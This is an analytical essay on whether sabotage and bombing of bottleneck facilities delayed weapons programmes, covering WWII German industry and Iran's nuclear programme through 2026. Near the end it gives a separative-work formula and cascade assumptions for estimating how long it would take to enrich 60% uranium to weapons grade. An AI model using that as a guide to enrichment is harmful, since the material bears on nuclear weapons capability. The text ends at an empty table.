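The aircraft industry comes closest to supporting the critics' strong claim, that an attack can speed a programme up. After heavy raids in February 1944, Speer's ministry took over aircraft production from the air force. Its staff cut the number of types, replaced poor managers and put idle machines to work. The air force accepted more new aircraft in March than in January, and it accepted 39,807 over the whole of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. However, plans to expand production already existed, and Speer might have taken over without the raids. The extra aircraft were of little use to Germany, because the air force was running out of experienced pilots and, soon after, fuel.

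### Synthetic oil

Germany had little crude oil of its own. It made synthetic fuel, mostly from coal, at thirteen large plants and three newer ones that contributed little. These plants were its only source of aviation petrol. The Allies began attacking them on 12 May 1944 and had hit every major plant by July. According to the Survey, the plants' output fell from an average of 310,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, a drop of about 95%. Aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Air University's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* similarly puts the fall in all petroleum products at more than 90%.

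No single raid did this. At Leuna, the largest plant, German crews could repair the damage quickly, but they had little time before the next attack.

| Attack (1944) | Production resumed | Highest level recorded before the next heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | After about 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity, early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53%, 19 July |
| 20 July | After 3 days | 35%, 27 July |
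| 28 and 29 July, then five more by 7 October | 14 October | 28%, 20 November |
| Six in November and December | – | 15%, January 1945 |

Between the first attack and the end of the war, production at Leuna averaged 9% of capacity. To keep it that low, the Allies attacked the plant 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times the tonnage they dropped on the bearing industry.

According to *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical* (2012), each raid did fairly ordinary damage, mostly to electric cables, water pipes, sewers and steam lines. Repairs needed only modest amounts of material but a great many workers.

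The recoveries also became weaker. In July this was partly because the bombers came back sooner. But from mid-October the repair crews had about five weeks with only one small raid, and they restored Leuna to just 28%, compared with 75% in about the same time after the attack of 28 May. Evidently the damage was accumulating, or the crews were running short of something they needed.

The German government responded much as it had over bearings. It put Edmund Geilenberg in charge and gave him priority for men and materials, and he used as many as 350,000 workers. But a synthetic oil plant was a large, connected structure that was hard to divide among small workshops, and the underground plants he began were unfinished when the war ended.

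Germany had no better source of fuel. Crude oil from Romania and Hungary had provided about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, but air raids and mines in the Danube cut deliveries from Romania, and Soviet troops occupied Romania in August 1944. Germany also made synthetic fuel by the Fischer-Tropsch process, which uses carbon monoxide and hydrogen. *German Oil Production*, a postwar British report that draws on data from Leuna's own offices, found that the main process, hydrogenation, supplied the overwhelming share of aviation fuel, and that Germany was hardly expanding Fischer-Tropsch production. Any new plants would also have been targets.

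That left Germany with its fuel stocks, which lasted about six months. The air force cut pilot training. In December 1944 the army began its last western offensive without enough fuel to finish it and counted on capturing some from the Allies. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks had no petrol and the Russians overran them.

The raids also did damage well beyond fuel. The same plants produced much of the nitrogen and methanol that Germany needed for explosives, and by the end of the war munitions workers were filling out shells with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped because the raids cut off its hydrogen supply from Leuna. Wu and colleagues' point about steps that share a supplier applies here, since one target turned out to support several industries.

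Allied planners were poor at predicting which losses Germany could make up. They expected too much from the bearing raids. They also left Germany's power stations alone, partly because they thought the grid could move electricity between regions. The Survey concluded that they were wrong about the grid too. The power system was short of capacity throughout the war, and German officials had discussed their fear that the Allies would find out.

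### The raid on Peenemünde

The German army had been developing rockets at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, since the mid-1930s. Unlike the bearing and oil plants, the site was working on a weapon not yet in use, the V-2 ballistic missile. Almost 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943. According to Defense Media Network, the first wave aimed at the staff's living quarters, the second at the workshops and the third at the experimental station, but only the second dropped most of its bombs on target. The Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, in a text on Google Arts & Culture, says the British meant to kill the rocket engineers and calls the raid "only a partial success".

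Estimates of the delay range from six weeks to six months. The six-month estimate comes from John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target and whose account is held by The National Archives. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, claimed six to eight weeks, according to WW2 Days' *RAF Damages Nazi Rocket Site*. Defense Media Network gives about six weeks. Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* says that post-war researchers generally agree on about two months.

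Searby's figure is probably too high. He also thought the raid had killed 250 scientific workers "of varying degrees of importance", while the Memorial Flight Club counts only two important scientists among the dead. The difference between a two-month and a six-month delay would have mattered a great deal in 1944. Germany began firing V-2s on 8 September, according to the National WWII Museum. Without the raid, it would have started in July if the delay was two months, a month after the Allies landed in Normandy, or in March if the delay was six months, while the invasion force was still gathering in England.

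Both dates assume the rocket would have been ready. A British intelligence report from June 1943, reprinted by GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, said the engineers had trouble controlling the rocket in flight and would probably prefer not to use it until "next year at least". If they were still working on the design in early 1944, the factory may have had some slack. Losing two months of production preparation would then have delayed the programme by less than two months, while losing two months of testing would have caused a longer delay.

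The raid's most lasting effect was on where Germany built the rockets. Peenemünde was one of three assembly sites, and bombers attacking targets near the other two had already unknowingly damaged them that summer, according to Weapons and Warfare. A few days after the raid, German leaders decided to move production underground, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde*. The new factory, Mittelwerk, occupied tunnels in the Harz mountains, and the engineers moved test firing to Blizna in Poland. Concentration camp prisoners dug out and fitted the tunnels, and thousands of them died. The rocket programme had already used such prisoners, 18 of whom died in the raid, but the move underground greatly expanded its use of forced labour.

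The Survey called the attacks on Peenemünde "not effective", partly because the Germans had already moved V-2 production underground. They moved it in response to the August 1943 raid, so that reason may hold for later attacks on the site but not for that one. This is a clear case of the redirection that critics describe. The state kept the same weapon and staff, lost a few weeks or months, and ended up with a factory that bombers could hardly reach. Production might eventually have moved underground without the raid, as other German industries tried to do.

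The British lost about 40 bombers and did not quickly return. Searby wrote that photographs taken a few days after the raid showed extensive damage to every part of the site.

### Heavy water at Vemork

A ton of ordinary water contains at most about 150 grams of heavy water. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro could extract it in quantity only because its Vemork plant, which made hydrogen for nitrogen products, was already the world's largest for splitting water with electricity. No other plant made significant amounts of heavy water. Germany gained control of Vemork when it invaded Norway in 1940, and German scientists planned to use heavy water as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows the neutrons.

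The Allies attacked the supply four times. In November 1942 they sent 34 British soldiers in two gliders. Both gliders crashed, and 41 soldiers and airmen died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans. On 28 February 1943, nine Norwegian soldiers climbed down into the gorge below the plant and up the other side. Some of them placed about 4.5 kg of explosives on the 18 cells in the cellar that performed the last stage of concentration. The raid killed nobody and, according to Defense Media Network, destroyed the equipment and more than 1,000 pounds of heavy water.

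The Germans had the equipment working again within two months but produced no heavy water for five, according to the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes in Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues' *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (1995). They probably had to build up the concentration in the cells again from the start, so losing the stock may have delayed them more than losing the machinery.

On 16 November 1943 American bombers attacked the plant. Grimnes counts 173 of them and says that they badly damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines but hardly touched the cells in the cellar. Hydro's *1943 the heroes of telemark*, the company's own history, counts 140 and says that they "totally destroyed" the power station and the electrolysis plant. The accounts agree that the Germans then gave up production at Vemork. Although the bombers missed the equipment that the saboteurs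 had destroyed, they ended production, which the sabotage had only interrupted. The bombing had cut off the cells' supply of power and partly concentrated water, and the Germans could expect the bombers to return.

The Germans decided to ship the remaining, partly concentrated heavy water to Germany. On 20 February 1944 three saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinnsjø, and most of the heavy water sank with the ferry. Fourteen Norwegians and four Germans died.

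Grimnes quotes Jomar Brun's estimate that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork and might have received twice as much without the attacks. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Grimnes thinks a shortage of heavy water was one plausible reason. But he concludes that the attacks had only a "modest effect" on the nuclear programme and none on whether Germany would get a bomb. German leaders had given up on building one by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack, because their scientists expected it to take longer than the war. Speer wrote in his memoirs that the scientists had told him not to count on anything for three or four years.

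The British did not know this when they decided in the spring of 1942 to stop the supply of heavy water. They knew that Germany was increasing production at Vemork and that their own side wanted a bomb, and they assumed that Germany wanted one too. Their intelligence improved during 1943, but they kept attacking in case it was wrong.

### Why Germany did not use graphite

Graphite can also serve as a moderator, and the American reactors that led to the first plutonium bomb used it. Germany would not have needed Vemork if it could have used graphite too. The usual explanation for why it did not is that the physicist Walther Bothe found, in a January 1941 experiment, that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in different countries, says this result forced the programme to depend on Norway.

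Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account, in which Germany missed an available route because of a mistake. Using modern data, they corrected Bothe's measured absorption from 9.2 millibarns (a unit for how likely an atom is to capture a neutron) to 7.7. The figure is about 3.2 for pure carbon and about 4.1 for the best American graphite of 1942, so Bothe's graphite did absorb nearly twice as much as the American product.

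The main cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil a reactor. Manufacturers made the purest graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. The Americans had an unusually clean coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens, which made Germany's best graphite, used imported American coke until deliveries ended in January 1940, and later had to use coke made from coal. By 1945 it was heating its graphite to about 3,000°C, hot enough to drive off many impurities but not boron. Park and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the Americans' improvement to finding low-boron coke and the rest to purifying it.

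Bothe did use too low a figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, but so did Enrico Fermi, who led the American experiments. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite purified by heat, which would still have contained the boron.

Heavy water may have been close to a true bottleneck for a German reactor. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Germany also could not enrich uranium on a large scale. If so, the Allies had found something that Germany could not easily replace or bypass. Destroying it still did not delay a German bomb, because nobody was building one.

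### Single and repeated attacks

| Target | Stock | Substitutes | Repair time | Repetition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | Substantial | Other types of bearing, dispersed plants, some imports | About a year to full output | Two raids in 1943, then a four-month gap | No measurable effect on essential arms production |
| Synthetic oil | About six months | Very few | Days to restart, over a month to reach 75% | Continual from May 1944 | Output down about 95% by September 1944 |
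| V-2 rockets | None in service yet | Underground factory, other test site | Six weeks to six months, by most estimates | No quick follow-up | Short delay, then a factory that was hard to bomb |
| Heavy water | Lost in the cellar and on the ferry | Graphite too impure | Under two months, but five without output | Four operations in 15 months | Supply about halved, no effect on a bomb |

Bearings and oil are the most useful pair to compare, because Germany responded to both attacks in almost the same way. Workers could repair both kinds of plant. But Germany could disperse bearing production and not oil production, and the Allies kept returning to the oil plants. Either difference might explain the results, and the evidence is not enough to fully separate their effects. The Allies were also much stronger by 1944. They dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of that year,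 compared with 150,700 in all of 1943, and they had long-range fighters to protect the bombers. The Survey warned that attacks on a target that had poor results in 1943 might have achieved far more a year later. Galbraith's "sadly useless" may therefore be a fair verdict on the raids the Americans could manage in 1943, but it is weaker evidence that bearings were a bad target.

A synthetic rubber plant at Hüls better shows what one attack achieves. American bombers hit it in June 1943 and closed it for a month. The plant took three months to get back to 72% of capacity and seven to recover completely. If output rose steadily between those dates, Germany lost nearly three months' production from the plant. Leuna would probably have lost less from a single raid in May 1944. But the Opel truck factory at Brandenburg never recovered from a single attack on 6 August 1944, by which time Germany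 had many other repairs to make.

These results do not carry over directly to a strike in peacetime. An army burns fuel every day, so German forces had to fight without the petrol that Leuna failed to make in the autumn of 1944. A state working on its first bomb can usually wait a few months and finish later. The Allies also had to suppress Leuna only until their armies arrived, which took a year. A peacetime attacker has no such end date and may have to find and bomb each replacement for decades. Each new raid also requires another political decision, while a wartime air force can put the plant back on its target list.

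German repair crews worked under blockade and continual bombing, whereas a state struck once in peacetime may be able to import parts and rebuild undisturbed. On the other hand, many of Schweinfurt's machine tools survived partly because Allied bombing was inaccurate, and guided weapons might destroy such tools today. Only about 20% of the bombs the Allies aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

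## Sabotage and agreement in Iran before June 2025

Unlike wartime Germany, Iran could make repairs in peacetime. It repaired its enrichment plant at Natanz after the Stuxnet attack of 2009–10 and again after an explosion in 2021. Inspectors tracked the plant's machines and output, although they could see less by 2021. Between the two attacks Iran also agreed to limit its enrichment, so we can compare how much time sabotage and an agreement each gained in the same programme.

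### A thousand centrifuges

Engineers connect centrifuges in groups called cascades, which enrich uranium in stages. In 2009 each cascade at Natanz held 164 machines of Iran's oldest model, the IR-1. Over about six months from late 2009, IAEA cameras at the doors recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment. Diplomats cited by Warrick in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* put the losses at 900 to 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of the plant's total, but hundreds of new ones soon arrived.

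Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the IAEA's quarterly reports to locate the damage. The number of installed machines had risen steadily to 8,692 by November 2009. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant.

Stuxnet may not have broken all of these machines. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright's institute that up to 10% of IR-1s could fail in a normal year. At that rate a plant of this size would lose about 430 in six months anyway, so the virus might account for little more than half of the thousand. Inspectors who examined the broken machines could not tell why they had failed.

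The plant's output nevertheless rose. Jones (2011) calculated in *What Cyber Attack?* that Natanz was making about 90 kg of low-enriched uranium a month by February 2011, 60% more than in 2009. Iran had about 8,000 centrifuges installed there but was feeding uranium into cascades containing only 5,184 of them. Outsiders did not know why the rest were idle. If some of the idle centrifuges worked, Iran had spare machines and could lose several hundred without reducing output.

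### Did Stuxnet cost Iran time?

Albright's institute and Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, agree that Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium, but disagree about how the plant would have developed without the Stuxnet attack. In February 2011 the institute called the effect "significant", according to Dawn, because the attack delayed the plant's expansion and used up some of a limited supply of replacement machines. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran.

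She pointed out that between May and August 2009 the number of operating centrifuges fell by more than 300, while the number being installed grew by almost twice as much. In an earlier study, reported by Energy Daily, she found that enrichment capacity grew more from 2009 to 2010 than in the year before.

The institute has the stronger argument about expansion. Barzashka's installation figures stop in August 2009, before Iran removed most of the broken machines. The number of centrifuges installed at Natanz had been growing steadily, but it was lower in February 2011 than in November 2009. Something held the plant back for more than a year. Stuxnet is a plausible cause, though poor manufacturing or a shortage of materials could have contributed. The plant also produced far less than its machines were designed to, so Iran could have lost production even though output rose.

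But the lost expansion made little difference to how soon Iran could have had material for a bomb. Jones estimated that the machines running in February 2011 could turn Iran's existing stock into 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 65 days. With 1,000 more machines, the same calculation gives about 55 days. On these figures, Stuxnet lengthened breakout time by ten days at most, unless it also kept Iran from building up a larger stock.

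Barzashka claims a "net benefit" partly because Iran became better at enrichment during the same months, but that does not show that the virus helped. She also argues that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found and made its engineers more careful. Hopkins, in *Stuxnet virus may have actually helped the Iranian nuclear program*, quotes her view that the attackers used their weapon too early, since Iran "was not on the brink of weaponising". The same attack during a rush to make weapons-grade uranium could have gained time when other governments most needed it. This is a good argument about timing, but nobody has measured how much the extra caution helped Iran, and it did not keep saboteurs out of Natanz in 2021.

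The shortage of replacement machines did not last either. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow.

### The fire of July 2020

Iran could replace broken centrifuges only if it had somewhere to build them. On 2 July 2020 a fire, which analysts suspected was sabotage, gutted a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. These newer models, such as the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6, enrich uranium several times as fast as the IR-1. The building had opened in 2018. Satellite images showed that the fire had destroyed about three-quarters of the main hall, and Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, in *3/4 of Natanz Centrifuge Assembly Hall Destroyed*, predicted a major setback to mass deployment "for years to come". According to DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire* (2020), Iran admitted that development could slow in the medium term and promised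 a bigger replacement building.

Iran began digging the replacement into a mountain near Natanz, but progress was slow. It also built an interim assembly plant, which opened in April 2021, nine months after the fire, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022). In 2022 some officials still expected the underground plant to start no earlier than 2024. The permanent replacement therefore took years, as Albright and his colleagues had predicted, but Iran could use the interim plant in the meantime.

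By 21 April 2021 Iran had installed up to 1,044 IR-2m and 348 IR-4 centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz. Murphy (2021) reported in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* that Iran planned four more cascades of IR-4s. These numbers overstate how quickly Iran recovered its ability to make centrifuges, because it had kept about 1,000 IR-2m machines in storage under the 2015 agreement and could reinstall them. The stored machines gave Iran time to rebuild the assembly line, much as stocks of bearings gave German manufacturers time in 1943.

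### Killings of scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four scientists linked to the programme. An attack in November 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons work before 2003. Iran blamed Israel.

The first four deaths had no visible effect on enrichment, which kept growing. The effect of Fakhrizadeh's death is harder to judge, because his experience was in organising bomb design, and American intelligence believed that Iran had stopped doing this. His death might have delayed Iran only if its leaders had decided to resume that work.

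Iran's parliament responded within days by passing a law, already under discussion, that required the government to enrich uranium to 20%, install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges and cut inspectors' access if sanctions stayed in place. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reduced inspections in February.

### The blackout at Natanz and the attack at Karaj

An explosion on 11 April 2021 cut the main and backup power to the underground halls at Natanz. A sudden loss of power can wreck spinning centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, which did not formally comment.

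After the attack, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said 60 centrifuges might need replacing, while a member of parliament, Alireza Zakani, said several thousand were damaged. According to the Washington Institute, 35 to 37 cascades were enriching uranium before the attack, and only 20 were in late May. The 15 to 17 cascades no longer enriching would have held roughly 2,500 to 3,000 centrifuges. Some may only have been switched off, but the total fits Zakani's account much better than Araqchi's.

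Workers replaced the damaged cables by 20 April. Iran produced about half as much enriched uranium that quarter as in the previous one. By November the number of working cascades had almost fully recovered, according to *2021 Natanz incident*. If recovery was steady over those seven months, the plant lost about two months' normal output.

In June 2021 another attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts, along with IAEA cameras there. Iran took down the remaining cameras and did not let inspectors install new ones until December. Production had reportedly resumed months earlier, and in January 2022 Iran told inspectors that it had moved the work to Isfahan. The attack interrupted production, but for a while inspectors could not see how many parts Iran was making. This made later estimates of hidden centrifuges less certain, which matters more to an attacker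 than the loss of a few months' parts.

### Why Iran began enriching to 60%

Two days after the April explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and it started within the week. It had never enriched above 20% before. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision a direct response to the attack, while Araqchi said Iran needed the material to make medical isotopes (Nuclear Engineering International, *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*).

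Iran enriched uranium to 60% in a separate, above-ground plant at Natanz. Murphy (2021), in *Iran Cuts Number of Centrifuges Enriching Uranium to 60% Purity*, reported that by 21 April Iran was using a single cascade of IR-6 machines there. This was not substitution in the usual sense, because one cascade could not replace the output of fifteen or more. But uranium at 60% needs so little further enrichment that even a modest stock could more than make up for the lost machines if Iran wanted a bomb quickly.

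Iran had already planned much of what it did that April. The December law had required the IR-2m machines. Iran had announced new advanced centrifuges at Natanz the day before the explosion, according to AFP's *Iran reports 'power failure' accident at Natanz nuclear site* (2021). Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had said in February that the country might enrich to 60% if needed. Engineers could hardly have started so quickly without the equipment and experience.

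Most likely, Iran could already enrich uranium to 60% and the attack prompted its leaders to do so. They had other reasons too. Talks in Vienna on restoring the 2015 agreement had just begun, and a stock of 60% uranium was something to bargain with. Araqchi said Iran was entering the negotiations "with strength and power". Without the explosion, Iran might have waited to enrich to 60% until the talks failed, as they eventually did, or might never have done so.

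If the attack did bring the decision forward, it did the attacker more harm than good. Iran lost about two months of low-enriched output and began building the stock that reached about 441 kg by June 2025. The saboteurs are not responsible for all of that stock, because Iran kept adding to it for four years and could have stopped at any time.

### The agreement of 2015

Negotiators had imposed much tighter limits on the same plants. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kg, according to the Cato Institute. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim deal that froze parts of its programme. It reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015, and the agreement's nuclear limits took effect in January 2016.

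Under the agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all IR-1s apart from a few machines kept for research. Only 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium, and only to 3.67%. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and agreed to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. It also removed the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor and filled it with concrete, which restricted the plutonium route as well.

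Jones's figures from 2011 help explain why the limit on stock mattered so much. He estimated that a plant with 3,772 centrifuges would need a year to make 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, but only about four and a half months if it started with 600 kg of uranium already enriched to 3.5%. An agreement that removed centrifuges but left the stock would have gained much less time. After 2016, Iran could keep only about a third of the stock that such a plant would need for one weapon.

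At the rate Jones assumed, 5,060 centrifuges starting with no stock would take about nine months to make 20 kg, or eleven months to make the 25 kg that many official estimates assume. The permitted stock would shorten this somewhat. On his assumptions, the American estimate of about a year therefore looks a little too long.

The estimates below come from analysts who assume different amounts of uranium per weapon, but the changes from row to row are much larger than those differences. The figure of less than two months is from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*.

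| Date | State of the programme | Time to make material for one weapon |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | After Stuxnet | Just over two months |
| Autumn 2015 | Agreement signed, limits not yet in force | Less than two months; two to three months by American estimates |
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | Limits in force | About a year |
| Early 2021 | Iran exceeding the limits | Three to four months |
| March 2022 | Iran holding uranium enriched to 60% | As little as a week |

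No act of sabotage added nearly as much time as the nine or ten months Iran conceded by agreement. The agreement also let inspectors monitor centrifuge workshops and uranium mills as well as the enrichment plants, which would have made a covert programme harder to supply. Inspectors could see less after the attack at Karaj.

### How the gain was lost

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. It exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and began enriching to 20% in January 2021. Breakout time had already fallen to a few months before the explosion at Natanz in April 2021.

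The reversal was quick because Iran had stored most of its surplus centrifuges rather than destroyed them, and its engineers kept their skills. Critics of the agreement had warned about this and about the expiry of its main limits after ten to fifteen years. Bombed centrifuges cannot be reinstalled, but Iran usually replaced the machines it lost to sabotage within a year. The agreement's limits lasted about three and a half years and might have lasted much longer if Washington had kept to the agreement.

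Sanctions and the election of Rouhani in 2013 explain Iran's willingness to negotiate at least as well as sabotage does. Defenders of sabotage can argue that it helped to bring about the agreement by gaining time for sanctions to work. The timing allows for this, since serious talks began about three years after Stuxnet, although the stock kept growing in the meantime. The argument would be stronger if Iran had been close to a bomb in 2010 and losing the machines had stopped it, but American intelligence did not believe that Iran was trying to build one.

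Sabotage could also hinder an agreement. The Arms Control Association (2021) said that the April explosion had damaged both the plant and the Biden administration's plan to return to the deal. The talks continued into 2022 and failed over several disputes, so the explosion was at most one reason for their failure. Still, Iran had uranium enriched to 60% and new experience running advanced centrifuges during the talks, and a new deal could have removed only the uranium.

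### Missile fuel and the mixers

On 26 October 2024, Israel attacked Iran's production of ballistic missiles, trying to exploit a narrower bottleneck, the large planetary mixers used to make solid fuel. Many of the missiles burn this fuel, a stiff blend of aluminium powder, a rubbery binder and an oxidiser, the chemical that lets the rest burn. A planetary mixer's blades turn while also travelling round the bowl. Ordinary industrial mixers are a poor replacement because unevenly mixed fuel can crack or explode.

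Satellite images showed destroyed buildings at Parchin and Khojir, two military complexes near Tehran. Axios reported Israeli claims that the strikes had hit 12 mixers, that Iran would have to buy replacements from China because it could not make them itself, and that replacing them could take at least a year. Iran's defence minister said that production had not been interrupted, though both governments had reasons to misrepresent the damage.

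In January 2025 Western officials said two Iranian ships would bring more than 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate from China. Iran could turn this into the oxidiser for roughly 260 medium-range missiles. The first ship arrived in February. A shipment of that size suggests that Iran expected to mix fuel again fairly soon, or that some mixers had survived. The shipment is weak evidence of repair, because Iran might have ordered the chemical before the attack or wanted it for its reserves.

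Iran also had ways to work around the loss of the mixers. It builds liquid-fuelled missiles, which do not need them, and it already had a large stock of finished missiles. It fired several hundred at Israel in June 2025, but most of these could have been built before the October attack, so the launches are weak evidence about whether the factories had recovered. When Israel went to war that month, its government cited Iran's rapidly growing missile production as one reason. If that assessment was right, the October attack had delayed production by less than eight months, rather than the year Israeli officials had expected.

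## Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran usually lost a few months of output to sabotage. In June 2025 Israel and the United States wrecked its enrichment plants, and by late 2026 the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran was repairing them. But Iran probably still had most of its 60%-enriched uranium and most of the people who knew how to turn it into a weapon. Iran is therefore the best recent test of whether surviving uranium and expertise can make up for lost plants.

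### From the twelve-day war to the blockade

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. It let them back into many of the undamaged ones, Grossi told the IAEA's board that November (IAEA, 2025).

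A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters on 4 May that the attackers concentrated this time on conventional military targets, although Israel hit several important nuclear facilities. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* stated in November that neither the United States nor Israel had launched major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. That can only be right if "major" means on the scale of the first campaign, because the 2026 attacks hit the yellowcake plant at Ardakan.

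By early summer Iran and the United States had agreed on a memorandum of understanding. Iran International reported that Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the memorandum, but the visits did not happen. On 21 July Trump threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Direct fighting had died down by October, though the war continued at sea.

The United States and Iran were at a stalemate in early December. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed until Washington met seven conditions. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again once it had a new government. It also cited an Associated Press story that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had come close to ordering new attacks but held off because he lacked American support. His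 office called that story false.

### What the strikes destroyed

*The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, a survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports damage at almost every step of the production chain from ore to weapon. How much the damage at each step matters depends mainly on whether Iran needs that step to build a first bomb.

The strikes destroyed Iran's only known yellowcake mill, at Ardakan, and its only known plant for converting yellowcake into gas for enrichment, at Isfahan. Iran may still have yellowcake in storage, but it can't enrich any until it builds another conversion plant. These losses don't affect uranium already converted to gas, including the stock enriched to 60%.

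Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges before June 2025, according to Albright. ECFR gives a similar total, with roughly 18,000 running at Natanz and Fordow and nearly 4,000 idle. Albright thinks the attacks destroyed most of the 22,000, while ECFR says only that they probably destroyed many of the running machines. The idle ones were more likely to survive, because a blast does far more harm to a rotor spinning at full speed than to a stationary one. Iran cannot replace its losses as it did after Stuxnet, because attacks also hit the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges.

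Albright says that Iran is "not enriching at all". He is probably right about the plants that outsiders can watch, since neither Natanz nor Fordow is operating. But outsiders cannot watch the plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the war. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is, whether it contains nuclear material, or whether Iran has installed centrifuges there.

A bomb needs uranium metal, so Iran would have to convert its enriched uranium gas. The strikes destroyed the main facility for this, also at Isfahan. ECFR expects that Iran could build another reasonably quickly or use laboratories elsewhere. This seems plausible, since a first weapon requires only tens of kilograms of metal. However, weapons-grade uranium is more dangerous to work with than natural uranium because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction.

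The attackers also targeted research on the weapon itself. At a site called Taleghan 2, Israeli bombs probably pierced a heavy containment vessel that Iran seemed to be burying. Engineers could have used the vessel to test explosives for a nuclear bomb. Albright counts about ten weapons-related sites destroyed, although he includes some because Israel linked them to weapons work. Iran has tested high explosives before and could build a new vessel.

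Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. ECFR does not separate deaths in 2025 from any in 2026. It thinks that the killings disrupted research and made successors harder to recruit and train, but that Iran has probably trained too many people for its knowledge to disappear.

Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than forty years at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told Israel National News in November 2026 that Iran still had all the people and expertise it needed to rebuild, and most or perhaps all of the equipment. His claim about equipment is hard to reconcile with the loss of so many centrifuges, unless he meant equipment for a small effort rather than for the old plants.

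The practical experience of the people killed may matter more than their number. Dennis estimates that the American weapons laboratories had only about fifty experienced designers at their peak, so a dozen deaths can be a large share of so few specialists. Anyone who worked on Iran's bomb design as a young engineer before 2003 would now be in middle age or older. Israel may have killed much of that group, or it may have killed mostly physicists and managers whose deputies can take over, and no published evidence settles which.

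### Uranium for ten bombs

The 60% stock matters more than the lost centrifuges because Iran had done most of the enrichment work before the strikes. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. At 60% purity, about 42 kg of uranium contains that much, so Iran's 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons, with a little left over. ECFR gives a range of nine to ten because some uranium-235 always ends up in the waste.

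Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to one weapon's worth of 90% uranium. The last column assumes a single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing 5 SWU a year, a reasonable round figure for Iran's better machines. The waste contains 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 in the three rows.

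| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time for one cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
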